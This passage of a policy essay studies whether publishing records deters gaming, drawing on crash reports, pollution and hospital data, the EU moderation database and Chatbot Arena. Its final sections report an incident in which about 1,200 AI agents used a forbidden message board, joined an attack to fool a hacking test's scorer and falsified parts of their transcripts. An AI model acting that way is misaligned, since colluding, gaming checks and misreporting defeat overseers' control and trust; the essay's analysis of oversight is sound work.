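The method comes from papers by Waymo researchers, including one in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* that compared the first 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. Peer reviewers could judge the method but not audit the mileage. The IIHS study is useful because people outside Waymo sorted the crashes. It found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes was almost the same.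 The results varied by city, with Waymo's crash rate only 35% below the human rate in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where there were few crashes.

IIHS isn't completely independent of Waymo, whose page quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". IIHS also took both the crash reports and the miles from Waymo. But Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than threefold to erase the 68% advantage. California's new rules should provide a check on part of the mileage, because about 55% of Waymo's driverless miles were in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

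The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies in its study didn't publish their driverless miles. It also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports, along with incidents that weren't real crashes, weren't on public roads, or happened with the automation off. Its president, David Harkey, concluded that the current data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of self-driving cars.

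### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

In its first public account, Cruise described the initial collision and said the car had braked hard. It showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. It also left the dragging out of the crash report it sent to NHTSA the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that around 100 employees already knew about the dragging when company representatives met the California DMV that day.

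The DMV said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play the whole video, but that connection problems may have prevented officials from seeing it. It also found that nobody from Cruise told them what the video contained. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, which it didn't name, and then obtained the full video from Cruise. It suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

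The omission came to light because officials could demand the full video, which the public couldn't do. Anyone reading only Cruise's statement and its federal report would have found two consistent accounts, both of which left out that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. The firefighters who freed her could see the car's final position, but the video was needed to show how far it had moved.

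The federal reporting duty still mattered because it allowed regulators to punish Cruise for the omission. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. California's Public Utilities Commission collected another $112,500. These sums were tiny for a company that had cost General Motors billions of dollars. Losing its permits did Cruise far more harm, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

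### Lessons for an AI incident file

Airbag deployments make a good basis for comparison because a company has little room to decide whether one happened. An AI incident file could define some events similarly. For example, a developer might have to report every time an agent connected to a server outside its permitted list, whether or not anyone considered the agent's behavior misaligned. The count would include many harmless events, as the crash file does, and somebody would have to sort them as IIHS did.

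The developer would also need to report the number of agent sessions in the same filing, under the same penalties. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, and the results make it look good. A company with a worse record has less reason to report its mileage, so a voluntary scheme would probably omit the rates outsiders most want to see.

California's rules for AI incidents keep the whole report from the public, whereas NHTSA publishes everything except a few fields that a company can ask to withhold. Tesla's fence crash shows that even one of those fields can change what a reader thinks happened. An AI company would have a stronger case for withholding a narrative that explained how to repeat an attack, but that wouldn't justify hiding whether a person or a model had been in control.

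## Does publication deter gaming, or only move it?

Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report even though the US government publishes such reports and fines companies for false ones. Officials found out later, but publication deters gaming only if companies expect to be exposed and behave better beforehand. They may instead keep gaming in ways the published record doesn't show. Economists have studied both responses among polluters, mine owners and hospitals.

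### When gaming pays

A company games a limit when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

The penalty can be a fine, a lost contract, embarrassment or a stricter rule. Penalties can't be limited to fines because gaming, unlike false reporting, is often legal.

Suppose a regulator working alone has a 10% chance of noticing a company's gaming. The company then publishes its record, and 20 outsiders read it, each with a 5% chance of noticing. If the regulator and the outsiders all work independently, the chance that everyone misses the gaming is 0.9 × 0.95^20, or about 32%, so the chance that somebody notices is about 68%.

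How much gaming publication can deter depends on the size of the penalty. California can impose at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. At that penalty, the regulator alone deters gaming worth less than $100,000, and adding the readers raises the figure to $680,000. Gaming that let a developer release a leading model a few months early would be worth far more. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, and with a fine of that size the same readers raise the figure from €60 million to about €400 million.

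The 68% is also fragile.

| Situation | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|
| Regulator alone | 10% |
| Regulator and 20 independent readers | 68% |
| Regulator and 5 independent readers | 30% |
| Regulator and 20 readers who all use the same method, so they succeed or fail together | 15% |
| Regulator and 20 independent readers, but the authorities act on only a quarter of the readers' discoveries | 24% |
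| Regulator and any number of readers, but the evidence isn't in the record | 10% |

Twenty people who estimate a model's training compute from the same published prices provide closer to one independent check than twenty. Adding more readers also doesn't help if the record leaves out the evidence of gaming.

A company can take advantage of that last case. Suppose it has two ways to get around a research cap, each with a penalty of $10 million if caught. Relabelling research jobs would gain it $5 million, and a reader of the published log might notice. Running the experiments on a partner's chips would gain it $4 million, and the log wouldn't show it. Before publication, each has an expected penalty of $1 million, so the company relabels and comes out $4 million ahead. After publication, the expected penalty for relabelling rises to $6.8 million. The company moves the experiments to its partner's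 chips, where the expected penalty is still $1 million, and comes out $3 million ahead.

In this case, publication ends relabelling completely and costs the company $1 million, but the amount of research stays almost the same. To tell deterrence from displacement, a researcher has to measure something outside the published log, because the log alone would make this look like a success.

### Silence, speed traps and confessions

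Companies might publish without being forced to. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why a seller who can prove the quality of its goods might do so voluntarily. Suppose five developers use 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of their compute for capabilities research, and the public prefers a low share. If none of them publishes, readers assume each uses the average, 30%. The developers at 10% and 20% publish to correct this. The average among the silent ones is now 40%, so the developer at 30% publishes, and then the one at 40%. Readers can then infer the last developer's share from its silence.

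In practice, the leading developers went seven months without publishing the training summaries that European law required. The argument rests on the assumption that publishing doesn't harm a developer, but a record can contain trade secrets. If publishing hurts each developer as much as being thought 12 percentage points worse, the developers at 10% and 20% still publish. The one at 30% would improve its image by only 10 points, so it and the two above it don't publish, and readers can't tell which of the three is worst.

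Readers also have to notice that something is missing, and most people have never heard of a training summary. They have to want the same thing too, but an investor may welcome a research share of 50% that worries a campaigner. Voluntary disclosure will therefore probably come from the developers with the best figures and the fewest secrets. A rule can count missing information against a company even when readers wouldn't, as the EU's General Court did when it let the Commission count every Zalando visitor whom the company couldn't classify.

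Publishing the rules of enforcement also shows companies where to game. Edward Lazear's 2006 paper *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* is about whether police should announce where they are watching. Suppose they can watch 10 of a city's 100 roads, and speeding on a road is worth $20 to a driver. If the fine is $100 and the patrols are secret, speeding costs him an average of $10 in fines per road, so he speeds everywhere. Announcing the 10 roads would slow him down on those. If the fine is $300, speeding under secret patrols costs him an average of $30 per road, so he slows down everywhere, and an announcement would let him speed on the other 90.

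Secrecy therefore helps only if the average penalty is already high enough to deter. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer reached a related conclusion about pay in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). An employee who knows exactly how his employer weighs several tasks concentrates on whichever pays best for the least effort. If he is unsure of the weights and dislikes risk, he spreads his effort more evenly, but he also wants extra pay for bearing the risk. A government can't reasonably keep a legal limit vague in this way, but it can keep companies from knowing which entries an auditor will examine, as the random draw of 30 projects in Dean and Larsen's plan does.

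Penalties can also discourage companies from reporting their own failures. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that people will confess only if confessing costs no more than the expected penalty for staying silent. If a developer faces a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million fine, it will report an incident only if reporting costs no more than $100,000.

Publication affects both sides of that comparison. If outsiders can find an incident themselves, publication makes silence riskier by raising the chance of detection. If only the company's own logs show the incident, publishing the report makes confessing more embarrassing without making silence any riskier. A public incident register may therefore attract reports of incidents that victims already know about and discourage reports of near misses inside the company. OpenAI said nothing about the German wiki until the day after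 outside researchers published, which fits that pattern. A developer can also avoid learning about most incidents by running monitors that miss them.

### Water companies and mines

The best evidence that publication can improve behaviour comes from drinking water. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to tell their customers each year which federal standards they broke. Suppliers that serve at least 10,000 people must mail the report to customers, while smaller ones have easier ways to comply. Bennear and Olmstead write in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* that large suppliers in Massachusetts had been breaking a standard about once every two years, and that mailing the reports reduced their violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. The underlying study, *The impacts of the "right to know"*, covered 517 suppliers from 1990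 to 2003.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis for the whole country, with 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. Suppliers with more than 500 customers had to publish their reports, while smaller ones only had to provide them on request. The study matched each supplier above the threshold with a similar one below it and compared how their records changed. Publication reduced health violations by about 0.039 per supplier per year, a 33% fall from an average of 0.119. The effect lasted for all four years the study could observe. Mailing the report or putting it online had no consistent effect beyond that of publishing it.

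The national effect disappeared when the study left out the 4,147 suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and allowed for a curved relationship between size and violations. Large suppliers may account for most of the improvement, perhaps because they have staff who can act on a bad report.

The study also checked whether suppliers had replaced one risk with another. A supplier can kill more microbes by adding more chlorine, but chlorine reacts with other substances in the water to form by-products that may cause cancer. Customers worry more about microbes, so a cynical supplier might add the chlorine anyway. Baker and colleagues found no rise in by-product violations. But these violations were already rare, and a supplier could have switched to disinfectants whose by-products the government didn't regulate until 2002.

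The researchers couldn't test whether suppliers chose their samples to avoid finding a violation. Earlier research found suppliers in Massachusetts doing this, but it took a year to compile the paper files, and nobody has done the same for 46,900 suppliers. Some of the 33% could therefore come from selective sampling rather than cleaner water.

It isn't clear why suppliers responded. Customers can hardly take their business elsewhere, since each supplier has a local monopoly and people drink only a tiny fraction of the water they buy. Bennear and Olmstead suspected political pressure, and doubted that suppliers had learned anything, because they were already reporting violations to the state. But if angry voters were responsible, we would expect the effect to vary with customers' income, race or politics, and the national study found that it hardly did. That study tentatively favors the explanation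 that operators improved their processes. They could have done so without learning anything new if the reports made managers pay attention. In that case, publication could do some good even if few outsiders read the record.

Evidence from mines supports the same conclusion. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress required companies registered with the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The mine-safety regulator had been posting those records on its website since 2000, so the law disclosed no new information. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines belonging to such companies with 23,533 other mines. Relative to the others, the companies' mines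 received 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and had 13% fewer injuries.

A company's record was hard to find on the old website, which listed individual mines, often under the name of a subsidiary. Financial reports put a company's whole record in one place, and top managers had to certify it every quarter. When a company reported that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment.

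As safety improved in the affected coal mines, output per hour fell, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This makes the safety gain more believable, because better paperwork alone wouldn't have reduced output.

Mine owners had less opportunity than water suppliers to manage the record, because government inspectors write the citations. But publication can influence inspectors too. Christensen and colleagues cite a study in which restaurant hygiene inspectors more often gave scores just above the cut-off for a better grade once customers could see the grades. If mine inspectors had been downgrading serious violations in the same way, the number of minor citations, which companies don't have to publish, would have risen, but it didn't.

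### Surgeons, cities and the sixth day

Surgeons can improve their published death rates without saving more lives, by choosing healthier patients. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjustment was imperfect, so surgeons had a reason to turn away patients who looked sicker than their charts suggested. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) compared elderly patients in those states with patients elsewhere, and found that surgeons shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse and cost more to treat. It found this by following heart-attack patients in general, including those who never had an operation and so didn't appear in any surgeon's figures.

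The published death rates could have been entirely accurate. A developer that had to publish its incidents per million agent sessions could likewise lower its rate without misreporting anything, by adding millions of trivial sessions or refusing difficult work that customers need.

Chinese cities measured their own air, so they could simply misreport it. From 2000 the government published a daily pollution index for major cities, and a day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". Officials' performance scores depended partly on the number of these days, rising steadily until 85% of the year qualified. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined daily readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. Real pollution varies smoothly, so readings just below the cut-off should be about as common as readings just above it. In about half the cities, the number of days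 at each level of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) changed abruptly at the cut-off. PM10 most often kept a day from qualifying, and the two pollutants that rarely did so showed no such change.

Closing factories near the end of a bad year could have produced more readings below the cut-off, but would be unlikely to produce a sharp break exactly at it. Ghanem and Zhang still call their evidence suggestive, because they had no independent measurements for most cities. They also found that suspicious readings were more common on clear, still days, when residents were least likely to doubt them. In *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, Chen and colleagues found a jump at 100 in the published index for 37 large cities. The jump grew after 2003, when the government tied an environmental award to the number of blue-sky days. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*,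 Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimate that Beijing manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days it reported each year.

Outsiders could look for a similar pile-up just below 10^26 operations if developers published their training totals. But the Chinese data covered around 400,000 city-days, while leading developers release at most a few dozen models a year, so three models at 9 × 10^25 could easily be a coincidence.

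In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many local agencies save money by measuring particles only one day in six, on a calendar it published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to check the air on the other five days. From 2001 to 2013, the air around 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties was 1.6% dirtier on days without monitoring. The difference exceeded 7% when the county's pollution had been above the annual standard the previous month.

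The comparisons make an innocent explanation unlikely. The difference did not appear around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. It also disappeared at 490 sites after they closed.

Pollution fell on the measured days and didn't rise on the others to compensate. Local governments seem to have helped, since they were 10% more likely to begin a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less, on a day when the monitors were running. The measurements were accurate, but everyone could tell from the calendar which days would be measured, like the drivers in Lazear's example who know which roads the police are watching. Sites that measured every third day showed almost no difference between measured and unmeasured days, so the EPA could probably have removed most of the incentive by doubling the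 number of measurements at sites that measured every sixth day. Measuring every day at all of those sites would have cost about $12 million more a year.

Figures that cover a single week of an AI company's work, like the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety in July 2026, could mislead in the same way. There is no sign that Anthropic arranged its work around that week. But if a rule fixed the reporting week in advance, a company could schedule its safety experiments for that week and its large training runs for the next. A year-round log would prevent this, unless the company could switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tests for that problem in air monitoring by checking whether monitors stop working on days when the county itself had forecast bad air. An auditor could similarly compare gaps in a compute log with the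 company's own training schedule.

### Better instruments, friendlier monitors

China later removed local officials' control over the measurements. From 2012 it connected cities' existing PM10 equipment to a system that sent readings directly to the central government and the public. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared the readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the change. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, to an average of 99.5, although satellite data showed no change in the air. The old reports had therefore left out roughly a third of the pollution.

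Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could assess individually, 33 showed clear signs of under-reporting, which tended to be worse in poorer and dirtier cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the change. The accompanying publicity about pollution may explain some of the increase, but residents had probably been relying on figures that were too low.

Better measurement also made the rules easier to enforce. Axbard and Deng found in *Informed Enforcement* that real-time monitors in China led officials to act against more local polluters and target them better, and that total pollution fell. In this case, the record went to people who could fine or close a factory.

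Cities found another way to game their air-quality readings. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an officials stuffed cotton gauze into them. In 2016 the central government therefore hired six private firms to run the stations and paid them itself, so that no city would be paying its own monitor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then became more likely to give those firms other business. Before the reform, the chance that a city had given a contract to the firm that would monitor it was 12.5%. Afterwards it rose by 16.6 percentage points. Cities led by officials still young enough for promotion accounted for the increase.

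After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but the satellite readings didn't fall. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that the contracts undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in those cities. Officials also took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station.

An AI auditor could face the same temptation even if a government paid for the audit. The firms that can check a compute log are likely to sell evaluations, security work or consulting to the same developers. Banning all such business would remove the temptation but might leave few qualified auditors. Requiring auditors to publish every contract with a developer would exclude fewer of them, and it would let outsiders do what Fisman and colleagues did.

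### Turning a report into a lawsuit

In the model, readers who notice gaming have no effect unless the company then faces a consequence. The US Clean Water Act gives readers a way to bring one about. A factory or sewage plant that discharges into a river needs a permit, which usually sets numerical limits. The plant tests its own discharge and sends the results to the regulator on a signed form that the public can read.

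Suppose a permit allows a monthly average of 30 milligrams of solids per litre, and the plant documents its own violation by reporting 42 for March. A local fishing club can write to the plant, the state and the EPA, wait 60 days, and sue. The club has to show that the pollution harms its members and that the violations are continuing or likely to recur. It generally can't sue if the government is already prosecuting the plant for the same violations.

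The judge can order the plant to comply and fine it more than $60,000 a day for each violation. The fine goes to the US Treasury, but the judge can make the plant pay the club's lawyers. A small group can therefore afford to act on a published form when the regulator is short of staff or reluctant to upset a large employer. In the table of detection chances, this would move a company from the 24% row, where the authorities act on a quarter of what readers find, towards the 68% row.

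Plants might respond by falsifying their reports, for example by writing 29 instead of 42. Baker and colleagues mention earlier research that found little sign of strategic avoidance in wastewater plants' self-reported data. Knowingly filing a false report is a crime, which presumably deters some of this, and a government inspector can check a report by taking a sample from the same pipe.

Readers can have some effect even without a right to sue. For *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2023), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues ran a nationwide experiment in China on firms that had broken pollution standards, randomly deciding whether citizens would complain about each firm publicly or privately. An early draft, *Citizen Participation and Government Accountability* (2021), reports that public complaints to the regulator on social media reduced later violations by 60%, air emissions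 by 12.4% and water emissions by 3.8%. Private complaints to the regulator had much less effect.

According to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI, extra likes and shares made regulators 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to investigate on site. Pollution didn't rise at the comparison firms, so regulators don't seem to have neglected one polluter to pursue another. Violations fell much more than emissions, though, which suggests many firms cut just enough to get under the limit.

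Most AI disclosure lacks the comparable numbers and the citizen lawsuits that the Clean Water Act provides. A permit and a discharge form give two numbers in the same unit, whereas the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires are mostly prose, so a reader has to interpret them before she can allege a violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law but couldn't sue for those penalties itself.

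A research cap would be easier to fit into this model, because the cap would be set at, say, 15% and the company might report 18%. Lawmakers would still have to decide who could sue. Someone who swims in a polluted river can show a judge how it affects her, but it is hard to say who suffers a specific injury when a developer exceeds its research cap by three points. A competitor that had kept to the same cap might have the best claim, but it would also have an obvious commercial motive. Shareholders can already sue over false statements in financial filings, but a company can game a cap while describing its compute truthfully.

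### What carries over to AI records

Nearly all these cases involved penalties, so penalties alone can't explain why some went well and others badly. How much freedom each organisation had over its own measurements explains more.

| Published record | Who measured | What the organisation could still choose | AI record in a similar position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water violations | The supplier | When and where to take samples | Incidents that a developer's own monitors find |
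| Mine-safety citations | Government inspectors | Very little | Few so far; results of tests that officials run themselves |
| Surgical death rates | Hospitals | Which patients to treat | Incidents per million sessions |
| Chinese air quality before automation | City officials | The number itself | A training total with no supporting figures |
| American air quality, one day in six | Local agencies | What happened on the other five days | Compute shares for a single week |
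| Chinese air quality after 2016 | Firms that the central government hired | The monitor's other contracts | An audited compute report |

The mine study is the most encouraging for compute disclosure, because Dean and Larsen want something similar, with compute figures in a financial filing that senior executives have to sign. But inspectors visited the mines several times a year and wrote the record themselves. Without similar inspections, a signed compute report is closer to the water suppliers' reports, where publication seems to have helped but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from careful sampling.

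Even the water result probably overstates how much publication alone would deter a leading AI developer. A water supplier that breaks a standard saves the cost of proper treatment but gains little else. A developer that secretly exceeds a research cap might gain a lead over its rivals, so the same chance of exposure would deter it less. But a few large developers get far more attention from journalists than 46,900 water suppliers do, and they hope to sell shares and win government contracts.

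The Chinese cities are the closest match for compute thresholds. The officials knew the cut-off, supplied the number themselves and had a career interest in the result. A developer near 10^26 operations also knows the threshold, does its own counting and avoids extra duties if the total comes out below it. The officials only had to adjust the number for a slightly dirty day to make it count as clean. A developer could get its total below the threshold without entering a false number, because there are legitimate disputes about what to count.

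None of these studies measured deterrence at an AI company. The closest evidence from AI is the rush to publish European training summaries around the time the Commission gained the power to fine. There was no comparison group of developers without the duty, so nobody can quantify the effect of the fines. The rush also looks partly like displacement, because the largest developers moved from publishing nothing, which anyone could spot, to publishing vague summaries, which are much harder to penalise.

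## How far can the public read technically complex records?

Most voters, journalists and judges couldn't make sense of a log of every job on a developer's chips, which could run to millions of rows. Vague summaries are hard to penalise, which is a reason to make companies publish detailed records instead, but publishing those records won't expose gaming if nobody can read them.

### The objection to data dumps

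The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that institutions had become more open without becoming more trusted, because a flood of unsorted information doesn't help people tell which claims are true. She later sat on the working group for the Royal Society's report *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), which asked for data to be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable.

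In one row of Dean and Larsen's invented log, mchen spends 96,000 GPU-hours on research. The row is accessible if anyone can download it, and intelligible if a reader can find out what the company counts as research. It is assessable if she can judge how far to trust it, for instance by knowing who chose the label and what that person stood to gain. It is usable if she can add it to the other rows. An unexplained spreadsheet would be accessible and usable, but the reader wouldn't know what she was adding up.

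Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) questions whether looking inside a system is enough to understand it, because its effects also depend on the people and other systems around it. It also warns that a company can bury an important fact among thousands of trivial ones, and that exposure changes little if readers have no power over the company.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that most people don't read the disclosures they receive with loans, medical treatment and online contracts, don't understand them if they do, and would rather have advice. This is convincing for mortgage forms, but it applies less to compute logs, because nobody expects the average ChatGPT user to read them.

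Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that disclosure can work when it reaches people as part of a decision they are already making, as a hygiene grade in a restaurant window does. Journalists, campaign groups and other intermediaries can turn raw data into something people can use, as the lab that graded Europe's training-data summaries did. A complex record is therefore worth publishing if some intermediary can read it and somebody acts on the findings.

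### 3.8 billion moderation decisions

The EU has tried publishing detailed records on a huge scale. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" for each decision to remove or restrict content. Each statement gives the grounds for the decision, the type of restriction and whether software made it. *Automated Transparency* (2024) describes these entries as a big change from older reports, which gave only totals for periods of six months or more.

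The counter on the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* has shown 3.8 billion entries from 367 platforms in 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Reading them all at one per second, without a break, would take 120 years. The most common violation listed is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which a reader learns very little.

Intermediaries have made the database much easier to use. Maynard used the Commission's software to condense about four terabytes of files into monthly totals for his site's page *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*. He warns that a few marketplaces dominate the numbers, with Google Shopping alone removing hundreds of millions of product listings in some months. The 3.8 billion figure is therefore far from a count of censored opinions.

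Researchers have also compared the entries with the platforms' own summary reports. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined all 353 million entries that eight social networks submitted in the first 100 days and found widespread inconsistencies, most of all at X. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. Outsiders could find this without special access because each platform had published two accounts of the same activity, but they couldn't tell which account was right.

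The Commission then standardised the summary reports from July 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the first batch with 630 million database entries from the same six months and found that all eight platforms still had problems. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days. The law requires entries "without undue delay", but X took a median of 31 days to report a decision and TikTok took almost 18. LinkedIn and Snapchat generally reported on the same day.

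YouTube reported 47 million monthly signed-in users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues generously added 8.5 million businesses and 2 million tourists to the population, and the reported figure was still 1.65 times the total. Google blamed privacy rules that limit its ability to recognise one person on several devices, though it should be able to recognise signed-in users more easily. It also complained that the Commission hadn't explained precisely how to count users. Anyone with a population table can see that 47 million is too high to be a count of people, but they can't work out how many users YouTube has.

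The database is much less useful for judging individual decisions. The entries exclude personal data and can't be matched to particular posts, so a reader can't check whether a platform was right to remove something. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that platforms formally comply but often leave out optional details that would make the entries more informative.

Enforcement has been modest. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million on X. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the decision concerned misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data. It didn't cover X's inconsistent database entries. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services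 Act* (2026), the Commission was still discussing data quality with the platforms a year later.

Outside readers helped with the case against X. Alaphilippe (2026) writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission relied on several packages of evidence from civil society groups. *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, reports that the Commission accepted research findings as evidence and that X had approved barely 5% of researchers' requests for data. Outsiders could test a checkmark or an advertising archive by using the website, so these violations were easier to demonstrate than an error somewhere in millions of entries.

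### The best of ten chatbots

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, publishes a record that looks much simpler. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. With the usual formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Developers advertise their ratings and have a strong incentive to game them, even though the ratings aren't legal limits.

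*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. Meta tested 27 versions privately in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

The research team included staff of Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They combined public votes with records that the operators had shared with Cohere about its models, and collected more contests from the site. They inferred who owned the unnamed models by prompting each one to name its developer, a method that sometimes gives wrong answers. A rating looks the same whether the developer made one attempt or 27, so the public ratings alone wouldn't have revealed the practice.

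In the team's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The size of the gain depends on how much the versions differ. If ten scores are drawn at random from the same bell curve, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A gain of 100 points therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. If the versions are identical and their scores differ only through luck in the voting, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer will look about 15 points better than it is.

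The operators called the simulation flawed and said that private testing was no secret, that any developer could submit more models, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. They were partly right about the size of the effect. A developer that tries ten truly different versions and releases the best has a better product, at least according to the site's users, and new votes after release should remove most of the luck from its score. But the researchers also submitted several versions of real models and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

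The operators kept private testing but indicated they would change how the site chooses which models to show. Publishing how many versions each developer had tested would have settled part of the argument without revealing any unreleased model's score.

### METR reads the Hugging Face files

Almost no outsider could have read the record of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face without help. OpenAI invited two people from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's research pace, and one from the research group Redwood to examine it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to have. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

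OpenAI planned a single visit of two days but then invited the reviewers back twice, because each visit exposed gaps in the data.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Message board data | What the reviewers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | 150,000 entries, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The same 1.2 million | The transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity |
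| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The same 1.2 million | Who had written most messages, and that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

The transcripts included the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and many were millions of tokens long. At an average of 5 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would total 6.5 billion tokens, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to read them. The reviewers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for particular behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. They ran 12 of these searches over the full set.

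Speed also mattered, because 12 searches of the same average length would take at least 32 hours, most of a two-day visit, at the initial limit of 40 million tokens a minute. OpenAI raised the limit to 400 million, which would cut the minimum to just over three hours.

To see how much was missing from the transcripts, the reviewers took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the transcript that each came from. A small first sample suggested that the 285 transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. With the larger set of transcripts, the AI tools traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and identified the probable author of another six. The reviewers concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. With one message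 in 100 still untraced, missing agents could account for nearly 5% of the activity, so I would say only "over 95%".

The transcripts also helped explain the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test, and Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to learn how its automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. The two motives were hard to separate. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the AI tools classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts. The reviewers had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including such causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

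### The same files without the access

About 87% of the 1.2 million entries on the message board were fragments of some 6,000 files, which the agents had split up to fit the board. If OpenAI had simply posted the data online, a careless reader would have reported 1.2 million messages. A more careful reader could have reassembled many of the files, counted the actual messages and seen the agents assigning work to one another. But she couldn't have read the agents' private reasoning, so she would have known much less about why they joined the attack.

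A well-funded group that also had the transcripts could probably have reproduced much of the report. The reviewers estimated the times of most actions from clues in the transcripts, and needed only 20 exact times from OpenAI to check the method. But the computing for the analysis cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits. OpenAI also had to switch off the filters that stop GPT-5.6 Sol from working on hacking material. A university group might not be able to afford the computing or get the filters switched off.

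The biggest loss for a public reader would have been the chance to ask for more data. If OpenAI had published only the first 285 transcripts, a reader who also had the message board could have compared the two and discovered that most of the activity was missing, but she couldn't have made OpenAI look for the rest. The reviewers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had assembled the data.

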